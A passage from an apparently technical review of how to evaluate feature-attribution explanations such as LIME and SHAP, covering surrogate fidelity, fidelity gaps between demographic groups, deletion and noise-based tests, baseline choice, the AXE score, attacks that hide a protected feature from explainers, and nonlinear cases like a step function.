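If a straight line fits the model badly, a more flexible surrogate may fit it better. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, replaced LIME's regression with a neural decision tree. This starts as an ordinary decision tree fitted to the neighbourhood. The method then turns the tree's yes-or-no splits into smooth curves and adjusts them all together to match the model. Their black-box model was a neural network with four hidden layers. The results on six of their eight datasets were:

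| Dataset | R², linear | R², neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

Stability is the average cosine similarity between explanations of the same input from repeated runs. The neural tree had the higher R² on seven of the eight datasets but was less stable on all eight. It also takes more computation, because every explanation requires training a tree and then a small network.

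The linear surrogate had the highest R² on Ames Housing, at 0.865, which suggests that the network is close to linear around most inputs. A tree has to approximate a straight slope with a series of steps, and an ordinary decision tree had an R² of only 0.506.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that some instability is acceptable because variation between runs can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That would help only a user who runs the method many times and can recognise the best result, since a single run gives just one explanation from a wider range.

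*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) changes both the surrogate and the sampling. Its method, HF-LIME, samples directly from the region around x instead of sampling widely and giving distant samples less weight. It then fits a piecewise linear model made of hinges. A hinge such as max(0, z − 2) is zero until z reaches 2, then rises linearly.

Averaged over five datasets, three kinds of model and six neighbourhood widths, HF-LIME's RMSE was 64.8% lower than LIME's. An earlier method called LEMON uses the same sampling but keeps a linear surrogate, and its error was 47% lower than LIME's. Much of the improvement therefore comes from better sampling, which does not require giving up a linear explanation. HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's. The errors for a neural network trained on the Wine data show how much the width matters:

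| Neighbourhood width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.101 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

LEMON was slightly better than HF-LIME at the smallest width, where the network is almost linear. It was also better at the default width for a neural network on the breast cancer data, with 0.228 against HF-LIME's 0.287.

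LIME's error of 0.811 is suspiciously high. The outputs are probabilities, so a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an RMSE of at most 0.5, and a least-squares fit cannot do worse than a constant on the samples it was fitted to. Shrestha and colleagues probably scored LIME on a neighbourhood quite different from the one it used for fitting. If so, the 64.8% overstates what a user would gain by replacing LIME's linear surrogate.

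A flexible surrogate also makes it harder to give each feature a single number. The R² of a neural tree measures how well the whole tree imitates the model, so a high R² does not show that a list of feature importances summarizing the tree is also faithful.

HF-LIME's summary of feature importance can be wrong even when its surrogate imitates the model perfectly. Shrestha and colleagues take each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and combine the contributions of all hinges that involve the same feature. Suppose the model is a straight line, 3·(z − 2). Hinges can reproduce it exactly as 3·max(0, z − 2) − 3·max(0, 2 − z). Adding the two coefficients gives the feature an importance of 0, and adding their absolute values gives 6, but the slope is 3 everywhere. Using the surrogate's slope at x would avoid the error.

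### Fidelity for different groups of people

A high average can hide poor fidelity for some groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines two measures of these differences. The maximum gap from average is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the group where it is lowest. The mean gap between groups is the average absolute difference in fidelity across all pairs of groups. If fidelity is 95% for a group containing nine-tenths of the people and 75% for a group containing the rest, the overall fidelity is 93%, the maximum gap from average is 18 percentage points and the mean gap between groups is 20 percentage points.

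In 2022, Balagopalan and colleagues measured gaps in fidelity between groups of people, using logistic regressions and neural networks trained on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and reoffending. They defined fidelity as the share of people for whom the explanation and the model gave the same class. For LIME, the largest gap between a group's fidelity and the average ranged from 0.1 percentage points, for a logistic regression on the reoffending data, to 21.4 percentage points, for a neural network on the law-student data, where the groups were defined by race. Yet every model's explanations had an overall fidelity above 84%.

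The minority group does not always get the worst explanations. For the neural network on the income data, the 2022 gap between men and women was 20.6 points, and the gap from average was 6.9. With two groups, the gap from average equals the gap between them times the share of the group with better explanations. That share must have been about a third, so the explanations were worse for the larger group.

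Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) found no gap between groups for SHAP when its explanations used every feature. Such explanations are guaranteed to match the model's output for the person being explained, and the test compares the two only at that point. The result therefore does not show that SHAP describes the model equally well around members of each group. SHAP's perfect local concordance in LEAF comes from the same guarantee. When the explanations used fewer features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. People often limit the number of features in both methods because short explanations are easier to read.

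Unequal errors can also make a model look fairer than it is. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the gap between groups in the surrogate's average output equals the model's gap plus the difference between the groups in the surrogate's average error. Suppose a model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, while the surrogates approve 55% and 45%. The errors are −5 and +5 points, so an auditor who relied on the explanations would see a gap of 10 points instead of 20.

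Two remedies tested in 2022 had limited success. The first fitted LIME's surrogate twice, giving extra weight the second time to the samples it had misclassified. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets but not on the reoffending data, and gaps of one to two points remained in some cases. The second remedy was to train a fairer model. On the law-student data, this cut the gap from 7.4 points to 0.8 for a decision tree that imitated the whole model. But the fairer model predicted that more than 99% of students would pass the bar exam, and almost any surrogate can imitate a model that nearly always gives the same answer.

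*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) later adopted both gaps, with accuracy as the score. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), published around the same time as the study by Balagopalan and colleagues, uses different measures. It compares groups on fidelity and other properties, including the stability of explanations and the number of features they use, and counts a difference only if it is statistically significant. It gives the example of a doctor who makes systematically worse decisions for one group of patients because the explanations for that group are less faithful. A difference in the number of features is not a problem in itself, although longer explanations may take more effort to read.

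## Tests that change the input and watch the output

If a feature mattered to a prediction, changing it should change the output. A tester can replace the features that an explanation ranks highest, run the model again and record how much the output changes. This test needs no ground truth or surrogate, so it works for any black-box model and any explanation that ranks features. But the tester has to choose the replacement values, and that choice can determine which explanation scores best.

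### Scores for a change in output

Sort the features by the absolute size of their importance, and let T be the top K. Two common scores are

deletion = |f(x) − f(x with T replaced)|

preservation = |f(x) − f(x with everything except T replaced)|

A good explanation has a large deletion score, because the features that matter were removed, and a small preservation score, because they were kept. Testers usually compute both scores for several values of K, plot them as curves and report the area under each curve.

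Studies of image models often use a signed version of deletion. The tester replaces the features one after another, starting with the most important, and adds up the outputs:

signed deletion = f(x with top 1 replaced) + f(x with top 2 replaced) + … + f(x with all F replaced)

A low score on the deletion test is good, because the output should fall quickly as the most important features are removed. The insertion test starts from an input that contains only replacement values and restores the original features in order of importance. The output should then rise quickly, so a high score is good.

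Prediction gaps use random noise instead of fixed replacements:

PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x with noise added to T)|

PGU = average of |f(x) − f(x with noise added to the other features)|

PGI is the prediction gap on important features and should be large. PGU is the gap on unimportant features and should be small.

These scores use only the order of the features. Infidelity also uses the sizes of the explanation's numbers, e. The tester subtracts a random change I from the input and compares the fall in output with the fall that the explanation predicts:

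infidelity = average of [Σ I_j·e_j − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

In the running example, f = 2·x1 − x2 + 3·x3, the coefficients predict every change exactly, so their infidelity is zero. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, the exact SHAP explanation (1, −2.5, 0.3) has an infidelity of 0.105. An explanation that gives every feature zero is only slightly worse, at 0.14. SHAP scores badly because infidelity uses its values as slopes. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average, as LEAF does, gives (2, −1, 3) and reduces the infidelity to zero.

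Testers can also get the direction of a score wrong. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited explanations of models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar. They replaced the top features with their averages and computed

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with T replaced)| / |f(x)|

Ralinirina and colleagues use a fidelity score that equals 1 when the output does not change at all, but they interpret a value near 1 as a large change. For a neural network, replacing LIME's top three features gave a fidelity of 0.984, and replacing SHAP's gave 0.839. By their formula, replacing LIME's features changed the output by only 1.6%, compared with 16.1% for SHAP's, yet they conclude that LIME's three features were important to the network.

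The mistake also affects the audit's Trust Score, which averages fidelity with a measure of stability. For this network, LIME scores 0.812 and SHAP scores 0.729. If a large change counted as good, SHAP would lead by 0.47 to 0.43.

### How the baseline selects the truth

The input in the running example is x1 = 0.5, x2 = 2.5 and x3 = 1, and the averages are 0, 0 and 0.9. The table shows how far the output falls when a tester changes one feature at a time. A negative number means the output rises.

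| Change to the feature | x1 | x2 | x3 | Matching truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with zero | 1 | −2.5 | 3 | Contribution |
| Replace with the average | 1 | −2.5 | 0.3 | Centred contribution |
| Lower by 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | Coefficient, times 0.1 |

Each kind of change therefore recovers one of the three candidate truths for a linear model. Prediction gaps add noise of the same size to every feature, so they favour explanations that rank features by coefficient. With a standard deviation of 0.1, PGI for a single top feature is 0.24 if that feature is x3, 0.16 if it is x1 and 0.08 if it is x2. If features were replaced by their averages instead, x2 would score best and x3 worst.

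When a test replaces several features together, their effects can cancel. The next table gives the area under the deletion curve (larger is better) for explanations that rank the features by the absolute value of each candidate truth.

| Ranking | Order | Area, average baseline | Area, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | x3, x1, x2 | 2.2 | 7.75 |
| Contribution | x3, x2, x1 | 3.1 | 4.25 |
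| Centred contribution | x2, x1, x3 | 4.6 | 4.75 |

With the average baseline, ranking by centred contribution scores best, as expected. With the zero baseline, ranking by contribution scores worst, even though replacing a feature with zero removes exactly its contribution. Replacing x3 lowers the output by 3, and then replacing x2 raises it by 2.5, so the total change shrinks to 0.5. Ranking by coefficient puts x1 before x2, so the total change grows to 4. A deletion curve based on absolute changes can therefore give a correct ranking a poor score when some features push the output up and others push it down.

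Signed deletion avoids this if the explanation also ranks features by signed value, with the largest positive value first. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found that, for linear models with a zero baseline, methods that rank features by contribution get the best possible score. They also concluded that if the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, the best methods rank by coefficient.

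The noise result has the wrong sign. Positive noise raises the output when a coefficient is positive, but a deletion score is good when the output falls. In the running example, the noise adds 0.5 to a feature on average. Changing the features in the recommended order, by coefficient (x3, x1, x2), gives average outputs of 3, 4 and 3.5, which add up to 10.5. The reverse order gives 1, 2 and 3.5, which add up to 6.5, so the recommended order is the worst one. It would be the best if the noise lowered the features. The broader conclusion still holds, because the ideal ranking depends on coefficients when noise is added and on contributions under the other kind of change.

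Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. For any test that scores how well an explanation predicts the effect of artificial changes, a researcher can define a new explanation method as whatever numbers minimise the error, and no other method can score better on that test. If the changes are normally distributed noise and the error is squared, the best-scoring method is essentially LIME, and it becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks. If the tester instead swaps features for their averages and weights the samples as SHAP does, the best-scoring method is SHAP.

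### Rankings and unrealistic inputs

Picard and colleagues found the same dependence in image classifiers. In 2024 they scored more than 15 explanation methods on ResNet50, a widely used image network, with over 2,000 photographs. They replaced pixels with baselines such as single values, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels, and the methods' ranking by signed deletion changed a great deal with the baseline. A researcher could therefore make a method look good by choosing a favourable baseline.

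Insertion gave a more stable ranking in the 2024 tests, which covered 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations of ResNet50. But insertion starts with an image made entirely of baseline pixels. Picard and colleagues measured the distance from each altered image to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation, and found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. They argue that insertion mainly rewards methods that quickly bring the image back to something the network recognises. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which other researchers had proposed as a more consistent measure, did not remove the dependence on the baseline.

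Tabular data has the same problem. Suppose a loan applicant is 60 years old and has worked for 35 years. Replacing the age with an average of 40 creates a 40-year-old who has worked since the age of five. Data from real people would include no such applicant, so a large change in the model's output might come from the strangeness of the input rather than the importance of age.

An ideal baseline would remove the information in a feature and leave a realistic input. None of the existing baselines in the 2024 image tests did both. The ones that removed more information produced less realistic images, and the network still confidently predicted a class for most images made only of baseline pixels.

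A generative model can replace the removed part of an input with something realistic, but the replacement may restore the information that was removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation highlights the snow. The generative model then replaces the snow with more snow, so the output barely changes and the correct explanation gets a poor score.

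Their solution is to search for an image that produces zeros in the network's last hidden layer and use its pixels as the baseline. In the 2024 tests, this baseline removed information more efficiently than the others while staying closer to the training data. However, the search requires access to the network's internals, which a tester of a black-box model does not have, and each network needs its own baseline image.

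#### Retraining the model

ROAR, one of the metrics in XAI-Bench, avoids testing a model on unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on data without the highest-ranked features. Because the new model is trained on inputs like those in the test, a fall in accuracy reflects lost information. But the test then measures a different model from the one the explanation describes.

In the thermometer example from the discussion of the blame problem, the original model uses only the second reading. If the tester removes that reading and retrains, the new model can use the first reading and be almost as accurate. The second reading would then look unimportant under ROAR. Retraining measures whether the remaining data can replace a feature, not whether the original model used it. It also takes more computation, since testing five explanation methods at ten removal levels each would require training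 50 new models.

### Calibrating a test on a decision tree

Researchers can try a perturbation test on a transparent model before trusting it on a black box. *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) does this in three phases, using three classification and three regression datasets.

In phase 1 they trained a decision tree on each dataset and treated the features on an input's decision path as the true ones. They averaged ten explanations of each input to reduce random variation. They measured recall, as Ribeiro and colleagues had, and also precision, the share of the explanation's highest-ranked features that were true.

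In 2021, LIME and SHAP both had a recall of at least 0.75 on every dataset tested. The largest gap in SHAP's favor was on the Adult income data, which has 104 features after encoding. LIME's recall there was 0.756 against 0.992 for SHAP, though its precision was higher, at 0.958 against 0.850. Some of the recall scores are less impressive than they look, because a random ranking would have reached about 0.67 whenever the longest path in the tree exceeded the number of features. In those cases, the test took two-thirds of all features from the explanation. This rule applied to the Bike Sharing data, where LIME reached 0.803 and SHAP 0.822.

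In Phase 2, Velmurugan and colleagues used the tree to set up a test that would not need its decision paths. They divided each explanation's weights into ten bands by size and looked for the cut-off that best matched the true features. For classification, they chose the top seven bands for LIME and the top eight for SHAP. For regression, they chose the top nine for both.

They also needed a range of values for each feature over which the explanation was supposed to hold. LIME's default bins provide this range. For SHAP, they collected the feature values whose SHAP values were within 50% of the explained input's for classification and within 30% for regression.

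The test then replaces the selected features ten times and computes the average relative change in output:

change = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| / f(x)

If the new values lie inside the ranges, the output should stay about the same, and explanation-supporting fidelity is 1 minus the change in output. If the values lie just outside, the output should move, and explanation-contrary fidelity is the change itself. The change is relative, so a fall in probability from 0.8 to 0.6 is a change of 0.25. The tester needs both scores because an explanation that selected only irrelevant features would have perfect supporting fidelity.

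Phase 3 applied the finished test to XGBoost models, each of which adds up the outputs of 100 decision trees. The 2021 results for the classifiers were:

| Dataset | Fidelity | LIME, single tree | SHAP, single tree | LIME, XGBoost | SHAP, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Supporting | 0.931 | 0.982 | 0.811 | 0.898 |
| Diabetes | Contrary | 0.465 | 0.448 | 0.502 | 0.117 |
| Breast Cancer | Supporting | 0.929 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
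| Breast Cancer | Contrary | 0.378 | 0.670 | 0.113 | 0.008 |
| Adult | Supporting | 0.904 | 0.803 | 0.673 | 0.982 |
| Adult | Contrary | 0.159 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.118 |

The results on the single trees can be compared with those from phase 1. For Diabetes and Adult, the method with better precision also had better supporting fidelity, and the method with better recall had better contrary fidelity. Breast Cancer does not fit this pattern. LIME and SHAP both had perfect precision and almost identical recall on it, yet contrary fidelity was 0.378 for LIME and 0.670 for SHAP.

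On XGBoost, SHAP had better supporting fidelity on all three datasets, and LIME had better contrary fidelity. Velmurugan and colleagues concluded that neither method was clearly better. The test itself may explain part of this pattern. LIME's ranges are bins and SHAP's are sets of similar SHAP values, so moving just outside the range can be a large step for one method and a tiny step for the other.

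The 2021 regression results were uninformative because supporting fidelity was exactly 1 and contrary fidelity exactly 0 for both methods, on every dataset and both types of model. Velmurugan and colleagues suggest that the changes were too small to move an input to another leaf of the tree, so the output stayed the same. That is possible, but the classifiers are also built from trees, and their scores varied. It is also surprising that no change crossed a split, since one of the regression trees had more than 3,500 of them. A fault in the experiment would explain the results equally well.

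### When deletion and accuracy disagree

In their 2023 test on 40 datasets, Rahnama and colleagues computed deletion and preservation curves as well as accuracy, the agreement between an explanation and the model's contributions. The most accurate method often did not have the best deletion and preservation scores. For logistic regression, LIME had the highest average accuracy, but permutation importance had the best deletion and preservation scores. For naive Bayes, SHAP was the most accurate, while permutation importance had the best preservation score. Linear regression was the only model for which the same method, SHAP, led on both accuracy and the curves. Even there, results could differ on individual datasets such as Delta A, where LIME was the most accurate but did not have the best deletion or preservation score.

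Rahnama and colleagues conclude that a good deletion score does not guarantee an accurate explanation. Their example is a logistic regression that uses two features. If an input's value for one feature equals the average, replacing it with the average doesn't change the prediction, so the feature appears unimportant in the test even though the model uses it.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because a feature at its average does have a centred contribution of zero. The accuracy score uses contributions, whereas their illustration replaces features with averages, which measures centred contributions. Permutation importance also estimates the size of the centred contribution in a linear model, so it should do well under such a replacement. The disagreement in the 2023 results therefore shows that a tester cannot substitute deletion for a ground truth that rests on a different baseline,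 but it does not show that deletion is a bad test.

### Explanations built to deceive

A model's developer can exploit unrealistic inputs. In a 2019 attack by Slack and colleagues, a model uses a protected feature such as race or sex to make decisions about real people, but switches to a harmless feature, called a foil, for inputs unlike the real data. LIME and SHAP query the model on many artificial inputs, so they rank the foil as the most important feature, and an auditor who trusts them would miss the discrimination.

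The same trick can work against tests that perturb the input, since they also query the model on artificial inputs. Rawal and colleagues tested this with ten such models trained on data about credit, reoffending and crime. They wrote the explanations by hand instead of running LIME or SHAP, ranking the protected feature first in some and a foil or another feature first in others. A good score should be higher when the protected feature is ranked first than when a foil is.

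PGI failed for three of the ten models and PGU for seven. AXE, a score that Rawal and colleagues introduce, passed for all ten. The table gives three of the cases, with one foil each:

| Data and target of the attack | Score | Names protected feature | Names foil | Names another feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, LIME | PGI | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.018 |
| German Credit, LIME | AXE | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.617 |
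| COMPAS, SHAP | PGI | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.009 |
| COMPAS, SHAP | AXE | 0.968 | 0.761 | 0.527 |
| COMPAS, LIME | PGI | 0.006 | 0 | 0.067 |
| COMPAS, LIME | AXE | 0.992 | 0.739 | 0.534 |

The count overstates how well PGI does. On the COMPAS model built to fool LIME, PGI passes because it scores the correct explanations at 0.006, which is above 0, but it scores explanations that name an unrelated feature at 0.067, about ten times as high.

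#### How AXE works

AXE uses only real inputs. It scores an explanation by whether people who are similar in the features it names also receive the same prediction:

1. For each input x, take the n features with the largest absolute importance.
2. Keep only those columns of the dataset.
3. Find the k inputs that are closest to x in those columns, and take a vote among the model's predictions for them.
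4. Check whether the vote matches the model's prediction for x.

The score is the share of inputs for which it matches. A tester can repeat this for every n and report the area under the curve of score against n. The tester must leave x out of the search, which the published steps do not mention. Otherwise, with k = 1, x would be its own nearest neighbour and almost every explanation would score 100%.

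Rawal and colleagues illustrate the difference from PGI with four clusters of points centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model ignores the second feature and predicts 1 when the first is above zero. Nearly all points whose first feature is close to that of (2, 2) have prediction 1, so an explanation that identifies the first feature as important scores about 1. Points whose second feature is close to that of (2, 2) are split between the classes, so an explanation that identifies the second feature as important scores about 0.5.

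PGI can distinguish the two explanations only if the noise is large enough to move the point across zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this almost never happens. It happens 2% of the time with a standard deviation of 1 and 16% with 2, but noise that large often puts the point between the clusters, where there are no real data.

#### The principles behind it

Rawal and colleagues base AXE on three principles that they propose for any score. The preferred explanation should be able to change with the input (local contextualization) and with the model (model relativism). The score for an explanation of a real input should not depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs (on-manifold evaluation).

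They argue that agreement with a linear model's coefficients violates the first two principles. Like Rahnama and colleagues, they object that the coefficients are the same for every input. They add that an explanation gets a perfect rank score if it gives both features positive values and ranks the first above the second, whether the coefficients are 0.99 and 0.98 or 0.99 and 0.01. PGI and PGU violate the third principle.

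The criticism of rank scores also applies to AXE, which ignores the sizes of the numbers. An explanation that gives two features 0.99 and 0.98 gets the same AXE score as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. AXE also ignores signs, so it would not detect the error if a high income counted in an applicant's favour in the model but against them in the explanation.

### Predicting the output without being used

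AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. In the thermometer example, an explanation that listed only the reading the model never uses would still score about 97%, because the two readings are so similar.

This limits what the perfect record in the deception test shows. On real data, each model's decision depended on the protected feature alone, so neighbours who shared that feature were almost certain to share the prediction. The foils were much worse predictors of the model's decision. A lender who wanted to hide the use of race could pick a foil that is strongly correlated with race, such as a detailed postcode, and AXE would give the false explanation nearly the same score as the true one.

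The test can also score an explanation that names a relevant feature no higher than one that names an irrelevant feature. Suppose a model predicts 1 when x1 and x2 have the same sign, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative. Neither feature alone predicts the output, so with n = 1, an explanation that names x1 scores about 0.5, the same as one that names an irrelevant feature. Using n = 2 solves this case, but as n grows, the explanations share more features, and when n includes every feature, they all get the same score.

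The score for an uninformative explanation also depends on how often the model predicts each class. If a model approves 80% of applicants, a vote among many randomly chosen neighbours will nearly always be for approval, so it will match 80% of the model's predictions. Reporting the score of a random explanation alongside AXE would show this.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, January 2026) is a follow-up that connects AXE to choosing between models. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may work differently inside. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues argue that good explanations should reveal such differences, so that a developer can avoid a model that relies on a protected feature. Their only evidence is the deception test from 2025, with the same numbers.

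AXE cannot distinguish between models whose predictions match completely on the dataset, because it uses only the dataset, those predictions and the explanation. If one model uses race, another uses postcode, and both make the same prediction for everyone in the data, AXE gives any explanation the same score for both models. Rawal and colleagues state that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes, but this holds only if no other feature predicts the output equally well. To tell the two models apart, a tester would have to change race without changing postcode. That may create a combination that never occurs in the data, which is what on-manifold evaluation is meant to avoid.

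### Changing features inside a language model

Researchers can run the same kind of test on quantities inside a model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the language model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Many such features correspond to something a person can recognise.

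They trained a logistic regression to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using 32,768 of these features, and computed SHAP values for it. Then they increased each of 116 fairly often active features inside the language model and measured how this shifted its next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful".

The size of a feature's SHAP value, averaged over 2,000 sentences, had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of the feature's effect. When the comparison included signs, to test whether SHAP values matched the direction of the effect, the correlation was −0.054, indistinguishable from zero. The regression's plain coefficients matched direction much better, with a correlation of 0.410, but had no reliable correlation with the size of the effect.

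The result for direction provides little evidence about how well SHAP explains a single prediction. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value averaged over many sentences is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's average in those sentences and its average in the background sentences. The 2,000 sentences and the 100 background sentences come from the same collection of reviews, so this difference is close to zero and its sign is largely due to chance. The experiment increased each feature, so the direction of the effect should match the sign of the coefficient, and to some extent it did.

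SHAP values for single sentences avoid the averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero in 100 sentences and compared the effects with the SHAP values for the same sentence. Among active features, the correlation was 0.202 for size and 0.144 for direction.

SHAP values for a linear model are exact, so these low correlations do not show that SHAP misdescribed the logistic regression. The experiment measured effects in the language model, which may not use the features as the regression does. This is the blame problem again, with the regression in place of the planted rule. But for anyone who wants to know what drives the language model, the SHAP values were still a poor guide to what happened when its features changed.

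Explanation methods can agree with each other and still match the measured effects poorly. When Xie and Al-Moubayed replaced the regression with a small neural network, SHAP and two gradient methods ranked the features similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between methods. But the methods' correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none of them reliably predicted the direction of those effects.

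## When there is more than one correct explanation

For a linear model, a tester has to choose between coefficients, contributions and centred contributions, but each feature has only one coefficient. In a nonlinear model, a feature's slope depends on where the tester measures it and over what distance, so several different numbers can be correct at once.

### A step function with many slopes

Suppose a model has a single feature z and outputs 1 when z is above zero and 0 otherwise. The input to explain is x = 0.5. The methods still disagree, even though with one feature there is no credit to divide and no correlation between features.

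| Number | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at x | 0 | What would a tiny change in z do? |
| Change from a baseline of −0.5 | 1 | How much higher is the output than at the baseline? |
| Slope of the best line, s = 0.1 | 0.000015 | What is the trend very close to x? |
| Slope of the best line, s = 0.5 | 0.48 | What is the trend at a moderate distance? |
| Slope of the best line, s = 2 | 0.19 | What is the trend over a wide range? |

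The last three rows come from least-squares lines through artificial inputs with a normal distribution centred on x and a standard deviation of s, all with equal weight. The slope of such a line is the covariance between inputs and outputs divided by the variance of the inputs. Here the covariance is s·φ(x/s), where φ is the standard normal density, and the variance is s², so

slope = (1/s)·φ(x/s)

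At s = 0.1 the jump is five standard deviations away, so almost every sample has an output of 1 and the line is almost flat. The slope peaks at s = 0.5, where the spread equals the distance to the jump. At larger values of s, the same rise of 1 is spread over a wider range, so the line flattens again.

The standard methods give different answers again. If the data are spread evenly from −2 to 2, SHAP with the data as its background gives the feature 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Default LIME gives it 0.67, because the output is 1 in x's bin and averages 0.33 in the other three.

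The disagreement can also arise without a jump. Sarpong and Commey use the smooth function 1 − exp(−5z). At z = 1, its slope is only 0.034, but its output is 0.993 higher than at a baseline of zero. They list this among the failure modes of gradients, but also observe that such failures occur when someone uses a method to answer a question it was not designed for. The gradient is the right number for a user who wants to know whether raising z further would help.

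### What LIME's coefficients measure

Garreau and von Luxburg derived what default LIME estimates for any model with bounded outputs, not only a linear one. Their theorem assumes that x lies within the range of the training data, and it leaves out the ridge penalty. As the number of samples grows, each coefficient approaches a value given by a formula, which rearranges to

coefficient of feature j = (average output when feature j is in x's bin) − (average output when it is in any other bin)

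Both averages use LIME's distance weights. A feature the model never uses therefore gets a coefficient of zero. The coefficients for a sum of two models are the sums of their individual coefficients, and a small change in a model's outputs has a limited effect on its explanation.

The kernel width still matters and can even change a coefficient's sign. Suppose a model has two features and outputs 1 if both are in the same bins as x or if neither is, and 0 otherwise. With four bins and a kernel width of 0.5, each feature gets a coefficient of 0.42. With the default width, which is 1.06 for two features, each gets −0.32. The narrow kernel gives most weight to inputs whose other feature is still in x's bin, and for these inputs, moving a feature out of x's bin lowers the output. The wide kernel gives more weight to inputs whose other feature is outside x's bin, and for these, the same change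 raises the output.

In a 2020 experiment, Garreau and von Luxburg saw a coefficient change sign in this way for a kernel regression trained on the Wine data. They call this worrying and recommend wide kernels, which keep the coefficients stable. But a stable sign may still be wrong for a user who cares about small changes to the input.

Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer*, analyses a version of LIME that measures distance on the raw feature values rather than the bins. In a 2020 experiment, this version explained the model 10·x1 − 10·x2 with coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1, but at a width of 0.53 the second coefficient was zero. A feature of a linear model cannot disappear this way in default LIME, because the width does not affect its explanations of linear models.

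Methods with different definitions can also give similar explanations. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) reports that, for smooth image models, LIME's coefficients resemble Integrated Gradients values summed over each patch of the image.

### No explanation is best in every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe an explanation as the linear function that best approximates the model in some neighbourhood, under some measure of error. They show that eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient, fit this description and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. The least-squares line in the step example corresponds to C-LIME, which draws normally distributed samples around x. The plain gradient also uses normally distributed samples, but it matches the model's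 slopes instead of its outputs and shrinks the samples' spread to zero.

This account needs a qualification for models with jumps. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over the same samples as C-LIME, and an earlier proof showed that the two methods agree on average. For the step function, however, every sampled gradient is 0, so SmoothGrad returns 0 at any spread, while C-LIME returns 0.48 at s = 0.5. Han and colleagues argue that a surrogate with the same slopes as the model must have the same outputs, apart from a constant, but their proof integrates the slopes, which misses jumps. The outputs of decision trees and random forests change only in jumps, so this exception covers many models of tabular data.

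The framework leads to what Han and colleagues call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all inputs. By the theorem, however well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. For the step function and squared error, d is 0.25, because no line can be closer than 0.5 to both 0 and 1 at the jump.

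The theorem rules out a linear explanation that is accurate everywhere, unless the model is linear. It does not show that two neighbourhoods a user might care about must conflict. The proof uses a neighbourhood chosen to contain an input that the explanation gets badly wrong, and this input may be far from x or unlike any real data. In the step example, though, ordinary neighbourhoods do conflict. The table gives the mean squared error of each line at each spread.

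| Line | Error at s = 0.1 | Error at s = 0.5 | Error at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for s = 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.159 | 0.401 |
| Best for s = 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.075 | 0.487 |
| Best for s = 2 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.091 |

Each line has the lowest error at its own spread. At s = 2, the line for s = 0.5 does worse than a constant prediction of 0.5, which has an error of 0.25 everywhere. A surrogate fidelity score can therefore identify the best line only for a chosen neighbourhood.

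If the model is linear, d is zero and one explanation can be best in every neighbourhood. Han and colleagues use this exception as a test for choosing between methods. A method should recover the model whenever the model belongs to the same class as the explanation. This is a reasonable minimum, but it again requires a choice between coefficients and contributions. To recover a linear function of continuous features, an explanation has to supply the coefficients. SHAP values do so only after a conversion like LEAF's, which fails if a feature is exactly at its mean.

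### What an attribution leaves open

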